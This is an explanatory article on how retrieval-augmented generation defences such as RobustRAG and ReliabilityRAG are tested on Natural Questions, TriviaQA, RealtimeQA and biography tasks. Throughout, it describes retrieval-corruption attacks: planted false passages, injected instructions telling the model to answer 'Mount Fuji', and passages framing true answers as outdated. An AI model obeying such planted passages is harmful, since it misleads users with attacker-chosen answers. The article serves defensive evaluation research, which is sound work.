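# Question-answering benchmarks for testing retrieval-augmented generation against corrupted documents: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, RealtimeQA and biography generation

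## How a defence against corrupted passages is tested

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages that a search component fetches, as well as its training data. The passages may come from a fixed corpus such as Wikipedia or from the live web, as in Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. RAG gives a model newer or more obscure facts than its training data contains, but it also gives anyone who can publish a web page or edit a wiki article some influence over the answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five false texts per target question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system returned the answer they had chosen for 97% of those questions.

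Retrieval corruption is an attack that adds or alters retrieved passages to change the answer. Researchers have proposed several defences, which they mostly test on Natural Questions, TriviaQA, RealtimeQA and a task of writing short biographies. Other people built these four benchmarks for purposes that didn't involve an attacker, and whether they are suitable depends on what the test involves.

### One question, ten passages

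*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses "What is the name of the highest mountain?" as its running example. A retriever converts this question into a vector, compares it with the vector of every text in the corpus and returns the k most similar texts. In a web-based system, a search engine ranks the texts instead. Suppose k is 10, and five of the passages name Mount Everest while the other five discuss mountains in general without giving the answer. The system pastes all ten into the prompt with an instruction to answer from them, and the model returns "Mount Everest".

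Suppose an attacker controls one passage (k' = 1) and uses it to make Mount Fuji the answer, through either a false statement of fact or an instruction to the model. The new passage displaces the tenth-ranked honest passage, leaving five passages in the prompt that support Everest and one that supports Fuji. A sensible human reader would side with the five, but an undefended model quite often returns "Mount Fuji". Most evaluations test only this kind of insertion, although a stronger attacker could rewrite a passage already on the list and so destroy one of the five useful ones.

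Someone testing a defence usually puts the corrupted passage directly into the list of retrieved passages. A real attacker must first write a text that the retriever will rank among the top k, as Zou and colleagues had to do. The test therefore measures what happens after an attack on the retriever has succeeded.

### The measures

Nearly all measures score each question one or zero and average the scores over the set. They differ in what the model receives and in what counts as a one. The table gives the rule for each measure, with the percentages that Xiang and colleagues obtained in 2024 for Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, on 100 RealtimeQA questions with k = 10 and k' = 1. The RobustRAG results are for the keyword version of their defence.

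| Measure | The mountain question counts if … | No defence | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | the model names Everest with no passages at all | 8 | 8 (same model) |
| Benign accuracy | the system names Everest from the ten honest passages | 69 | 71 |
| Robust accuracy, prompt injection | the system names Everest although one passage contains an instruction to answer "Mount Fuji" | 5 | 72 |
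| Robust accuracy, poisoned passage | the system names Everest although one passage presents Fuji as the highest mountain | 16 | 72 |
| Attack success rate, prompt injection | the system gives the attacker's answer, Fuji | 66 | 15 |
| Attack success rate, poisoned passage | the system gives the attacker's answer, Fuji | 80 | 15 |
| Certified accuracy | a proof rules out every possible text of one corrupted passage as a way to stop the system naming Everest | 0 | 38 |

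The test needs a rule for deciding whether a response is correct. Each benchmark question comes with a gold answer, which is the answer or list of answers that counts as correct. Xiang and colleagues use a substring match, in which a response scores one if a gold answer appears anywhere in it. The main alternative is an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the response against a reference. Biographies have no single gold answer, so the judge gives each one a mark from 0 to 100, and the measures become average marks.

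Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not have to add up to 100. In the undefended system under prompt injection they add up to 71, so for at least 29 of the 100 questions the model either declined to answer or gave an answer that was neither the right one nor the attacker's. A response can also count toward both rates. For example, "Mount Fuji, not Mount Everest" contains both the right answer and the attacker's, so substring matching would count it twice.

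The gap between the two measures can get wide. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on three passages per question and corrupted one, two or all three of them. Among answers that had been right before the attack, the share that became wrong rose from 36% to 54% to 72%. The share of all answers that repeated the planted value went from 11% to 24% and then back down to 15%, while refusals climbed to 63%. Someone who looked only at the attack success rate would have thought the system safer with three corrupted passages than with two. (The test had just 37 distinct questions, so the exact percentages are loose.)

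Benign accuracy can also be measured incorrectly. In an earlier published version of Fasolino's experiment, the formula for the number of corrupted passages could never return zero, so every run in the "no attack" row included one corrupted passage. The corrected version checks that the two prompts are identical, byte for byte, when the number of corrupted passages is zero.

Robust accuracy holds only for the attacks an experimenter tried, and a better attack may lower it. Certified accuracy comes from a proof about the defence and covers anything an attacker might write in up to k' passages. RobustRAG has a robust accuracy of 72 and a certified accuracy of 38. It correctly answered the 34 questions that account for the difference under both attacks that Xiang and colleagues ran, but nobody has shown whether a better-crafted passage would make it fail on them or whether the proof is too conservative.

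### RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG

Most of the figures on these benchmarks that matter for defences come from evaluations of two systems. Chong Xiang, Tong Wu and Prateek Mittal co-wrote both papers, so agreement between the two evaluations is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. Both evaluations also used models released before 2025, so their scores are best treated as historical results.

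RobustRAG gives the model one passage at a time, so the mountain question takes ten separate calls. The four uninformative passages produce "I don't know" and are dropped, five produce some wording of "Everest", and the corrupted one produces "Mount Fuji". The system then extracts the keywords from each remaining answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those below a threshold. For short answers, the threshold is a fifth of the number of informative answers or 3, whichever is smaller. Here six informative answers give a threshold of 1.2, so the system keeps "Everest", which has a count of five, and discards "Fuji", which has a count of one. A last call asks the model the question again with the surviving keywords and no passages. A second version combines the separate calls while the model writes the answer, adding up the probabilities they assign to each possible next word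 or word fragment. Since no probability exceeds 1, one corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any total. For multiple-choice questions, the method reduces to a majority vote. The keyword version's protection lowers the quality of longer texts, because a list of keywords is a poor basis for a biography. With Mistral-7B and no attack, the average mark for biographies dropped from 78.4 to 64.8.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that also starts with one answer per passage and removes the "I don't know" answers. A small model trained to detect contradictions then compares every pair of answers, and the system looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. In the mountain example, "Fuji" contradicts all five "Everest" answers, so the largest set is the five honest passages. The model receives those five in full and answers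 from them, which is why the method suits longer texts better. On biographies with GPT-4o-mini and no attack, it scored 80.1, against 81 with no defence and 61.2 for RobustRAG. When two sets are equally large, the system takes the one with the higher-ranked passages, on the assumption that an attacker finds it harder to reach the top of a search page than the bottom. With ten passages there are only 1,024 subsets to check. For fifty, the system draws twenty small samples of passages, favouring the high ranks, and looks for the largest consistent set among the twenty resulting answers. In that setting, with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the attack success rate was about 22% when the corrupted passage stood first and about 1% when it stood last. Shen and colleagues also prove a different type of guarantee, which bounds the probability that a corrupted passage survives the filter, given assumed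 error rates for the contradiction detector, but does not certify individual questions.

### What a question set needs

Although the mountain question is a good illustration, it is a poor test item because almost any language model can answer it without the retrieved passages. A test needs to rule out that possibility first.

A defence should be tested on questions the model cannot answer without the passages. Otherwise, a correct answer under attack may come from the model's memory rather than the defence. Mistral-7B's closed-book accuracy, measured without passages, was 8% on RealtimeQA but 30% on Natural Questions. This matters for RobustRAG, which in one setting uses the model's own next word when the passages do not clearly favour one. Xiang and colleagues found that using this fallback more often sometimes raised certified robustness on Natural Questions but not on RealtimeQA, which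 they attribute to the closed-book scores. Fasolino's questions were even less suitable, because the model got 83.7% right with no passages and 77.6% with uncorrupted ones, although only the prompt with passages told it to answer from them alone. Newer models can answer more questions from memory, so the problem is growing. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark whose tested models include Claude Opus 4.6, usefully reports a no-retrieval baseline next to the scores under corruption.

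**Several passages carry the answer.** Both defences rely on uncorrupted passages outnumbering corrupted ones. Xiang and colleagues note that if the useful passages do not outnumber the malicious ones, even a person could not work out the right answer from the passages alone. If the mountain example had one fewer Everest passage, RobustRAG would have five informative answers and a threshold of exactly 1, so "Fuji" would appear in the final prompt beside "Everest". If only one Everest passage were left, ReliabilityRAG would face a tie, which the corrupted passage would win if it ranked higher. The example's five answer-bearing passages out of ten are also more than the benchmarks usually provide. When Shen and colleagues searched their retrieved passages for the gold answer word for word, they found it in 26% of them for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. A verbatim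 search misses paraphrases, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher, but these low figures explain why most tests use only one corrupted passage.

**The answers can be checked.** Marking a correct response wrong lowers robust accuracy just as a successful attack would. For example, a substring match with "Mount Everest" as its only gold answer would give "Sagarmatha", another correct name for the mountain, a zero. Short factual answers keep such cases manageable. Multiple choice, which *RAGStress* uses, removes most of them because the scorer compares a single letter. The computation needed for scoring also matters, because to certify one question, RobustRAG has to score every response that an attacker could bring about. This takes little computation with a substring match. With an LLM judge it takes so much that, for some of the biographies, RobustRAG scored a random hundred of the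 possible responses and marked the result as approximate.

A test question needs a plausible wrong answer, because without one the attacker has no target and the attack success rate is meaningless. In Fasolino's results, when a corruption swapped one name or number for another, the model repeated the false value in 15% of answers. When a corruption only inserted a "not", which denies the right answer without offering a substitute, the model repeated the denial in 1%. However, the data showed no clear difference between the kinds of corruption in how many right answers they spoiled. ReliabilityRAG also needs a wrong answer because it can only filter out an answer that contradicts the others, as "Mount Fuji" contradicts "Mount Everest". Such a contradiction is harder to guarantee in a biography. In one of their attacks on biography generation, Xiang and colleagues chose a line of vague praise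 for the person as the target output, which contradicts nothing in an honest biography.

A test question needs a right answer that stays the same between labelling and testing. The name of the highest mountain will be the same next year, but the answer to "who runs OpenAI", an example of a target question from Zou and colleagues, can change. If the experimenter fetches fresh web passages for a question labelled three years ago, the honest passages may all support a new answer, and the system scores zero for reporting it. Benign accuracy then falls without any attack, and the drop is wrongly attributed to the defence. Shen and colleagues ran into this problem with RealtimeQA, whose latest public questions appeared to date from 2023, so they reused the hundred questions that the RobustRAG team had released.

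The first and last of these requirements are hard to meet together, because facts that a model cannot know from training are mostly recent, and recent facts are the ones that change. The four benchmarks balance the two requirements differently. The last two columns give the number of questions in each evaluation.

| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Form of the answer | Usual scorer | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
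|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | queries that people typed into Google | a few words | substring match or LLM judge | 100 | 500 |
| TriviaQA | questions by trivia enthusiasts | a few words | substring match or LLM judge | not used | 500 |
| RealtimeQA | news quizzes | a few words, or a choice among options | substring match or LLM judge | 100 | 100 |
| Biography generation | names of people with a Wikipedia page | several sentences or paragraphs | LLM judge, 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 |

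## Natural Questions and TriviaQA: short factual questions with fixed answers

Natural Questions and TriviaQA both consist of factual questions with answers a few words long. People typed the questions in Natural Questions into a search engine because they wanted to know the answers, whereas quiz enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions already knowing the answers. This leads to many of the differences that matter in a corruption test. Quiz writers, for example, have good reason to make sure a question has only one answer, which people who don't know the answer can't check.

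### Natural Questions and the versions made from it

Tom Kwiatkowski and colleagues at Google released Natural Questions in 2019 as a test of reading comprehension. They gave annotators search queries, each paired with a Wikipedia page from the search results. For each pair, an annotator marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and a short answer, such as a name or a date, or recorded that the page had none. Each record contains the question, a rendered copy of the page and the annotations. The set has about 307,000 training records with one annotation each, plus about 8,000 development records and 8,000 test records with five each.

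People don't fully agree on the answers in Natural Questions. Google puts the upper bound for human performance at an F1 score of 87% on the long answers and 76% on the short ones. F1 penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

Defences are tested on passages that come from elsewhere, so a question supplied with its own page is of little use. In *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) removed the pages from Natural Questions for a different reason, to train a system that finds its own evidence anywhere in Wikipedia. They kept only the questions with a short answer and discarded answers of more than five tokens (words or pieces of words), because long answers tend to look like extracts from a page. Each item in the resulting dataset, NQ-Open, consists of a question and a set of acceptable answer strings.

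The 3,610 test questions of NQ-Open come from the original development set, because the answers to the original test questions are hidden. Its 79,168 training and 8,757 development questions come from the original training set. About 29% of the original training questions were kept, compared with about 45% of the original development questions, probably because five annotators are more likely than one to mark a short answer, so more of the hard questions got through. Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) report in *AmbigQA* that the way NQ-Open was built left its test set with too many difficult questions. Questions sampled from the test part are therefore somewhat harder than those sampled from the development part, although papers may call either sample "Natural Questions".

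The annotator answered the question from one page, as it stood on one date, and the answer was correct in that context. Without the page, a system answers the same question from all of Wikipedia or the whole web, where other pages may support other answers.

NQ-Open also drops the marked paragraph, so experimenters usually check whether a passage supports the answer by searching it for the answer's words. Common answers can match by accident. Lee and colleagues cite a question about the number of districts in Alabama, whose gold answer is "seven". A passage that describes Alabama as one of seven states with a certain tax on food contains the right string but is not about districts. NQ-Open also leaves out questions for which no annotator found a short answer. Every remaining question has a gold answer, so a system that declines to answer always scores zero, even when a corrupted passage has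 made declining sensible.

Zou and colleagues used another version, from BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests that Nandan Thakur and colleagues published in 2021. This version has 3,452 questions and a fixed corpus of 2,681,468 texts. Its labels mark which texts answer each question but don't include the short answers, so scoring a language model's responses requires gold answers from another source.

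| Version | Questions | What comes with each question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | about 307,000 training, 8,000 development, 8,000 test | a Wikipedia page, with long and short answers marked where they exist |
| NQ-Open | 79,168 training, 8,757 development, 3,610 test | one or more short answers |
| Fixed-corpus version | 3,452 test | labels for the relevant texts among 2,681,468 |

The size of the corpus affects how hard an attack is. Lee and colleagues split all of English Wikipedia, as of December 2018, into more than 13 million blocks of text, about five times as many as the fixed corpus holds. The texts in the two corpora differ in length, so the ratio is rough, but a planted text in the smaller corpus probably competes with fewer uncorrupted texts for a place among the top k. An attack success rate measured on the smaller corpus might not hold for all of Wikipedia, let alone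 the web.

### TriviaQA

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by collecting questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and then looking for evidence. They sent each question to the Bing search engine, removed the trivia sites from the results, and downloaded the top ten remaining pages. They also added the Wikipedia articles about people, places and things mentioned in the question. They kept only the documents that contained the answer string, which left 95,956 question-answer pairs and 662,659 documents.

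Nobody wrote these questions while looking at a particular page, so the evidence is often worded quite differently from the question. It also may not support the answer. Joshi and colleagues had a person check part of the collection, and the documents supported an answer for 79.7% of the questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75.4% of those with web evidence. All these documents contained the answer string, so for a fifth to a quarter of the questions the string appeared without supporting the answer. The rate may be different for short passages than for these whole documents, but this is a reason to treat string-search counts of answer-bearing passages as approximate.

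The gold answers in TriviaQA are lists of accepted forms. In a sample of 200 pairs, about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, and for these Joshi and colleagues also accept the other names that Wikipedia records for the same article. The other 7% were numbers and free phrases, which have a single accepted form. *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) reports an average of 13.7 accepted answers per question in TriviaQA and 1.2 in NQ-Open. A system that gives a person's stage name or a country's older name therefore has a much better chance of getting credit on TriviaQA than on NQ-Open. In 100 errors by an early reading system on TriviaQA, Joshi and colleagues found three wrong gold answers and three correct responses missing from the lists.

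Most work on open-domain question answering, in which a system has to find its own evidence, uses the "unfiltered" version of TriviaQA. For about 13% of its 110,495 question-answer pairs, none of the collected documents contained the answer. If a current search also fails to find the answer, the system will usually score zero on that question with or without an attack. The question then lowers benign and robust accuracy equally and gives no information about the defence.

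The name "unfiltered TriviaQA" also refers to more than one test set. Lee and colleagues discarded the documents and tested on 11,313 questions from the development set of the original release. *RetrievalQA* (Zhang, Fang and Chen, 2024) drew on a test split of unfiltered TriviaQA with 7,313 questions.

Quiz questions also contain more clues than search queries do. One example in the TriviaQA paper identifies Brigham Young by his presidency of the Mormons, his part in the settlement of Utah and his founding of Salt Lake City, although the last clue is enough. Extra clues exclude most alternative answers, which search queries often fail to do. They also help a search component that matches words. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, a system using BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, answered 47.1% of TriviaQA test questions correctly, compared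 with 45.0% for their trained retriever. On NQ-Open, BM25 scored 26.5% and the trained retriever 33.3%.

### Questions with more than one right answer

Min and colleagues measured how often NQ-Open questions have more than one right answer. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to each of 14,042 questions. For each answer, the worker also rewrote the question, with as few changes as possible, so that only that answer fitted. Two workers did this separately for each development and test question, and a third reviewed their results. The workers found more than one answer for 51% of the development questions and 56% of the test questions, and four or more for 16% of the test questions.

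In a random sample of 100 items, the most common cause of ambiguity was a description that matched more than one event (39%). For example, two characters in *Grey's Anatomy* marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7, so a question about the season of their wedding has two answers. In 27% of the items, the question left a property open, such as whether an episode count includes a special. In 23%, it used a name that fits more than one person or thing, such as Clay Matthews, the name of two American football players. Other questions didn't make clear what type of answer they wanted (16%), depended on when someone asked them (13%) or contained two questions (3%). An item could have several of these problems.

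"Over half" is a high figure, probably in part because the workers were told to look for alternatives. The answers they found also varied from worker to worker. Comparing the two workers' lists gave an F1 of only 60.8, and reviewers changed the annotations for 24% of the questions. The reviewed lists look more dependable, since agreement rose to 89.0 when the researchers checked 50 of them. There is also some sign of undercounting. Only 47% of the training questions, which had one worker each and no reviewer, were marked ambiguous, presumably because one person misses some answers. The figure is best read as the share of questions for which someone could defend a second answer. A RAG system would surely give that second answer for a smaller share of questions, depending on the retrieved passages.

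The original annotations show the same difficulty. Min and colleagues compared the five annotators' answers to the NQ-Open test questions in pairs and found that two annotators gave the same string only 49.2% of the time, which they attributed largely to ambiguity. Some of the disagreements are only in wording, because exact comparison treats "2001" and "November 2001" as different answers.

Reading through the questions beforehand won't remove the problem. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates ambiguity that is visible in the wording from ambiguity that depends on knowledge of the subject. Anyone can see that "Who won?" needs more detail, but the NQ-Open question "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?", Min and colleagues' main example, looks clear to a reader who doesn't know that the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16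 November.

The right answer can also depend on when and where a question is asked. *SituatedQA* (2021) treats the asker's date and location as part of the question, but NQ-Open records neither. "When does the new family guy season come out?" had a different answer every year, and Min and colleagues had to tell their workers to consider at most the three most recent events before 1 January 2018. The answer to a question about the legal drinking age would likewise depend on the country. If the sample of 100 contained only ambiguous questions, as its categories suggest, then the 13% that depended on time correspond to about one in fifteen of all the questions.

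These questions are especially hard to score fairly under one type of attack. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another defence against poisoned passages, describes an attack that gets the model to treat the correct answer as outdated and accept an invented newer one. If a question's gold answer dates from 2018, it may well be outdated. A model that gives up that answer is then partly right, but its response is simply marked wrong.

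### One ambiguous question under attack

The Harry Potter question shows how a second correct answer can look like damage. Suppose the only gold answer is 16 November 2001 and the search returns ten passages. Passages 1, 5 and 10 give the cinema release date, passages 2, 3 and 6 give the date of the premiere, and the other four are about something else.

With no attack, ReliabilityRAG drops the four uninformative passages. If its contradiction detector treats the two dates as incompatible, it finds two consistent sets of three passages and breaks the tie by choosing the one containing passage 1. The system answers "16 November 2001" and scores one.

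Now an attacker inserts a passage with a false date, say 21 December 2001, that displaces passage 10. Two passages support the cinema date, three the premiere date and one the false date. The three premiere passages form the largest consistent set, so the system answers "4 November 2001". The defence has excluded the corrupted passage and returned a true date, but the answer scores zero and is counted as another one lost to the attack.

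The table gives the scores for five possible responses, using a substring match.

| Response under attack | Score if only 16 November is gold | Score if both true dates are gold | Counts as attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2001 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 4 November 2001 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 4 November 2001 (premiere), 16 November 2001 (cinemas) | 1 | 1 | no |
| 21 December 2001 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 | no |

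If a question has a single gold answer and the true premiere date doesn't match it, accuracy scores that date as wrong, the same as a refusal. The attack success rate counts only the attacker's false date, so an experimenter who reports both measures can see how many of the responses marked wrong did not give the attacker's answer. Someone then has to read those responses to find out how many were correct.

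In this example, the answer changed because the corrupted passage pushed an uncorrupted passage off the list, not because of the false date. An irrelevant passage in the same position would also have changed the answer. A useful control is to rerun the test with a harmless passage in place of the corrupted one. If accuracy falls by the same amount, the loss comes from displacement rather than the corrupted passage's content.

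The experimenter can make the opposite error when choosing the attacker's target answer. If the target is 4 November 2001, three honest passages already support it, so any system that returns this premiere date appears to have been successfully attacked. Measuring the attack success rate before inserting any corrupted text identifies such targets, because a false answer should almost never appear in an unattacked run.

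An ambiguous question can also go from wrong to right under attack. If the system had chosen the premiere date before the attack and the cinema date afterwards, the attack would seem to have helped. Published results include gains under attack. When Shen and colleagues ran RobustRAG with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024, on 500 questions from Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 51.4% with no attack to 52.2% with a prompt injection in the last of ten passages, a net gain of four correct answers. Ambiguous questions, inconsistency in the LLM judge or the loss of an unhelpful tenth passage may each account for some of the gain. With the same model and attack, ReliabilityRAG fell from 60.2% to 59.0%, a net loss of six. Reading every response that changed wouldn't take long.

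A more systematic remedy is to use the *AmbigQA* annotations, either accepting every listed answer as correct or keeping only the questions for which the annotators found a single answer. The annotated test set has 2,004 questions, and about 880 of them (44%) have one answer. That is more than either RobustRAG or ReliabilityRAG used, although these questions may be easier than average.

### Training questions that reappear in the test set

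Lewis and colleagues checked how many test questions in NQ-Open and TriviaQA repeat training questions. They first compared answers, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles, and found that 63.6% of NQ-Open test questions and 71.7% of TriviaQA test questions have at least one accepted answer that also appears in the training set.

Repeated questions are a more serious problem than shared answers, which are unsurprising because many questions have answers like "India" or "2011". For 1,000 test questions from each set, annotators looked at up to 50 training questions with similar answers and marked any that asked the same thing. They found a match for 32.5% of the NQ-Open questions and 33.6% of the TriviaQA questions. In a sample of 100 matches, 81 differed by only a word or two. In a typical pair, one question asks where the cones in the eye are located and the other asks where cone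 cells are located in the eye.

Lewis and colleagues then split the scores of several systems from 2020 by type of overlap. The table shows the percentage of NQ-Open questions for which each of four systems gave an answer that exactly matched a gold answer.

| System | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer repeated | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which reads 100 retrieved passages | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
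| T5-11B, no retrieval | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, no retrieval | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer of the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last system can only give answers from the training set, yet it slightly outscored BART. It also beat BART on TriviaQA, with 28.9% of its answers correct overall. T5-11B, the larger of the two models without retrieval, did better on repeated questions than Fusion-in-Decoder did with 100 passages, but far worse on all other questions. In 2020, these scores in large part measured memory of the training set.

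These percentages don't apply directly to current defences, because the systems in the table were trained specifically on these question sets, whereas RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG prompt general-purpose language models. The overlap is still relevant because both question sets have been public for years and general models learn from web text. A test question with a near-copy in the training set has had more chances to appear in that text along with its answer. How much this raises any given model's scores is unknown, but measuring closed-book accuracy shows which questions the model can already answer without retrieved documents, wherever the answers came from.

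Zhang and colleagues' results suggest how common answers from memory had become by 2024. They gave GPT-4 9,336 questions without passages and removed every question where its answer shared at least one word with the gold answer. This left 1,271 questions. TriviaQA had supplied 7,313 of the original questions, so the filter removed more than four-fifths of those even if every remaining question came from TriviaQA. The filter is loose, since a wrong answer can share a word with the right one, but few of the questions were clearly beyond GPT-4's memory.

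### Comparing the two sets

The table compares the two datasets on the five properties that a corruption test needs. The shares of passages that contain the answer come from a string search by Shen and colleagues.

| What the test needs | NQ-Open | TriviaQA, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model can't answer from memory | weak: a third of test questions repeat training questions | weak: similar overlap, and GPT-4 knew most answers by 2024 |
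| Several passages with the answer | 31% of passages | 19% of passages |
| Answers that are easy to check | 1.2 gold answers per question, and over half the questions have another defensible answer | 13.7 gold answers per question, mostly alternative names |
| A plausible wrong answer | easy to find, but it may turn out to be true | easy to find, and the clues exclude most true alternatives |
| An answer that stays the same | a noticeable minority depend on the date or place | mostly stable, with some phrases such as "this year" |

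TriviaQA is the better set for scoring. Its alias lists reduce the number of correct responses marked wrong, and its clues make it less likely that a system will find a second true answer. Its answers should also stay correct for longer. Joshi and colleagues examined a sample of 200 questions and found that 34% referred to a time frame, such as "October 1959", which helps to fix the answer. None of the studies discussed here measured ambiguity in TriviaQA as *AmbigQA* did in NQ-Open, so TriviaQA's advantage on ambiguity is an inference from how people wrote the questions.

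NQ-Open has a larger share of passages containing the answer than TriviaQA, which matters for defences that rely on a majority. The source of the passages can matter more than the choice of dataset. Joshi and colleagues expected Wikipedia to state most facts only once and the web to repeat them, and they organised their evidence accordingly. If they were right, a defence that looks for agreement among passages will find little of it on either dataset when the corpus is Wikipedia alone.

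Both sets are weak on the most basic requirement, that the model should need the passages to answer. Defence papers use them anyway, partly because other papers do. Shen and colleagues justify their choice of benchmarks by noting that earlier work on the accuracy and robustness of RAG has used them widely. This familiarity has some value, since years of use have produced the ambiguity annotations and overlap labels that a new question set would lack.

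NQ-Open and TriviaQA are also attractive because their answers are short. Short answers can be checked with a substring match, which keeps the compute needed for RobustRAG's certification low. They also suit RobustRAG's keyword vote, so a good score on either benchmark is poor evidence of how well it handles longer responses.

Results on the same benchmark can be compared within one paper. Shen and colleagues tested several defences on the same 500 questions from Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and put a prompt injection in the last of ten passages. Accuracy was 41.0% with no defence, 59.4% with RobustRAG and 65.4% with ReliabilityRAG. AstuteRAG, a method for handling conflicts between sources, reached 55.4%. InstructRAG, which asks the model to explain which passages are useful, scored 38.8%, slightly worse than no defence. The questions, attack and judge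 were the same throughout, so the ranking is meaningful for that model and attack.

Scores from different papers are much harder to compare. The RobustRAG evaluation used fewer questions and a substring match, while the ReliabilityRAG evaluation used an LLM judge, so a difference of several points between them could come from the questions or the scorer. Adding TriviaQA doesn't solve this. Shen and colleagues found that its results largely mirrored those on Natural Questions and RealtimeQA, which suggests that it mostly adds similar questions. Publishing the list of sampled questions, with their dataset version and split, would help more, because other teams could then test their defences on the same questions.

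## RealtimeQA: news quiz questions that have become a fixed set

RealtimeQA takes its questions from weekly news quizzes so that they cover events that happened after a model's training data ended. This is meant to avoid the main weakness of Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which is that newer models can answer many of their questions without retrieval. RealtimeQA's builders posted a new batch every Saturday for about a year and a half but have since stopped, so the questions that defence papers use cover events from before any recently trained model's data ended.

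### The weekly quiz

Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) built *REALTIME QA* to test how well systems answer questions about the present, such as how many home runs the baseball player Shohei Ohtani has hit so far this season. Each week, they took about ten multiple-choice questions from each of the news quizzes published by CNN, USA Today and The Week, and posted them at 3 a.m. GMT on Saturday. They also ran each question through a Google search restricted to the three outlets' articles, and saved the text and publication dates of the top ten results. Other teams could use these articles or find their own, and had until the next batch appeared to submit their answers.

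The questions come in multiple-choice and free-answer forms. In a variant of the multiple-choice form, "none of the above" replaces one option at random. Sometimes it replaces the right answer and so becomes correct, so it is riskier for a model to choose an option just because the others look wrong. In the free-answer form, the model is given no options and must write its own answer.

The saved articles are a slightly odd basis for a corruption test because the search was restricted to three news outlets. An attacker who can publish a web page or edit a wiki can't get a text into those results unless one of the outlets publishes it. A test that inserts a corrupted passage among the saved articles therefore combines an attack on the open web with uncorrupted passages from a much more controlled source.

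### Results from 2022 and 2023

Kasai and colleagues ran six systems on each batch as it appeared. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 1,470 questions posted from 17 June 2022 to 2 June 2023. GPT-3 is the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Exact match requires the response to be identical to the gold answer.

| Model | Passages | Multiple choice | With "none of the above" | Free answer, exact match |
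|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | current news | 66.5 | 58.4 | 34.6 |
| BART | current news | 46.9 | 37.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-3 | none | 44.9 | 34.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia from December 2018 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 13.3 |
| T5 | none | 39.1 | 35.3 | 9.7 |
| BART | Wikipedia from December 2018 | 27.4 | 24.8 | 2.4 |

Current news passages more than doubled GPT-3's exact-match score, whereas old Wikipedia passages lowered it slightly. This dependence on current passages is the most useful property a question set can have in a corruption test, because a correct answer is then good evidence that the model used the passages. The multiple-choice scores are weaker evidence because the options themselves must have helped a lot. With no passages, GPT-3 chose the right option for 44.9% of the questions but wrote the right answer for only 15.3%.

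Kasai and colleagues, who built the benchmark, answered 300 of its multiple-choice questions with the help of Google and got 96.7% right. People who didn't build it might do a little worse, but the score suggests that, when the options are visible, few of the questions are unanswerable or have the wrong gold answer.

They also sorted GPT-3's free-form answers to the first six weeks of questions by hand. They judged that 52% were correct, 34% were wrong because the search hadn't found the necessary information, and 13% were wrong because the model had misread adequate articles. The questions in the 34% are of little use for testing a defence, since the system would probably get them wrong with or without an attack.

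The hand-sorted results also suggest that exact match scored these answers harshly. GPT-3 with current news scored only 28.7% on exact match over the same six weeks. If both figures describe the same set of responses, exact match rejected more than two-fifths of the answers that a person accepted. The substring match in the RobustRAG evaluation is more lenient, but it also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer.

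### Questions that need their options and their date

Quiz writers expect readers to see the options, and some of their questions make little sense without them. One question from June 2022 asks which "wildly popular show" had recently been approved for a new season, and the gold answer is *Squid Game*. A reader who sees the options only has to pick the show that fits, but in the free-answer form any popular show renewed around that time would be a fair response. Another question asks what the US tax authority announced it would do that week, and the gold answer is "Finish processing the backlog of 2021 tax returns". A substring match would credit only responses containing that exact eight-word phrase.

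The options can also hide a mistake in the question. One question from a July 2022 quiz is about which head of state announced his resignation that week, and the gold answer is UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson. Johnson was actually the head of government, since the Queen was head of state. Someone choosing from a list would hardly notice, but a careful model answering without options might reject Johnson or look for a president who resigned.

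Phrases like "this week" and "recently" cause a different problem because their meaning depends on the date of the quiz. Kasai and colleagues added the dates of the question and each article to GPT-3's prompt. In the first six weeks, this raised multiple-choice accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3%, but exact match was 28.7% with or without the dates. The effect was small because the search ran on the day of the quiz, when the newest articles were usually about the right week. It could be much larger for a system that searches years later with nothing to indicate which week the question refers to.

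Searching late lowers accuracy even when the delay is short. Kasai and colleagues repeated the search at different times after the questions appeared. GPT-3's accuracy held steady or improved for about 24 hours, then fell substantially. They attribute the drop to the growing gap in time between the questions and the articles. They used only six weeks of questions and did not test delays of several years, but the result is a good reason to use the saved articles instead of a new search.

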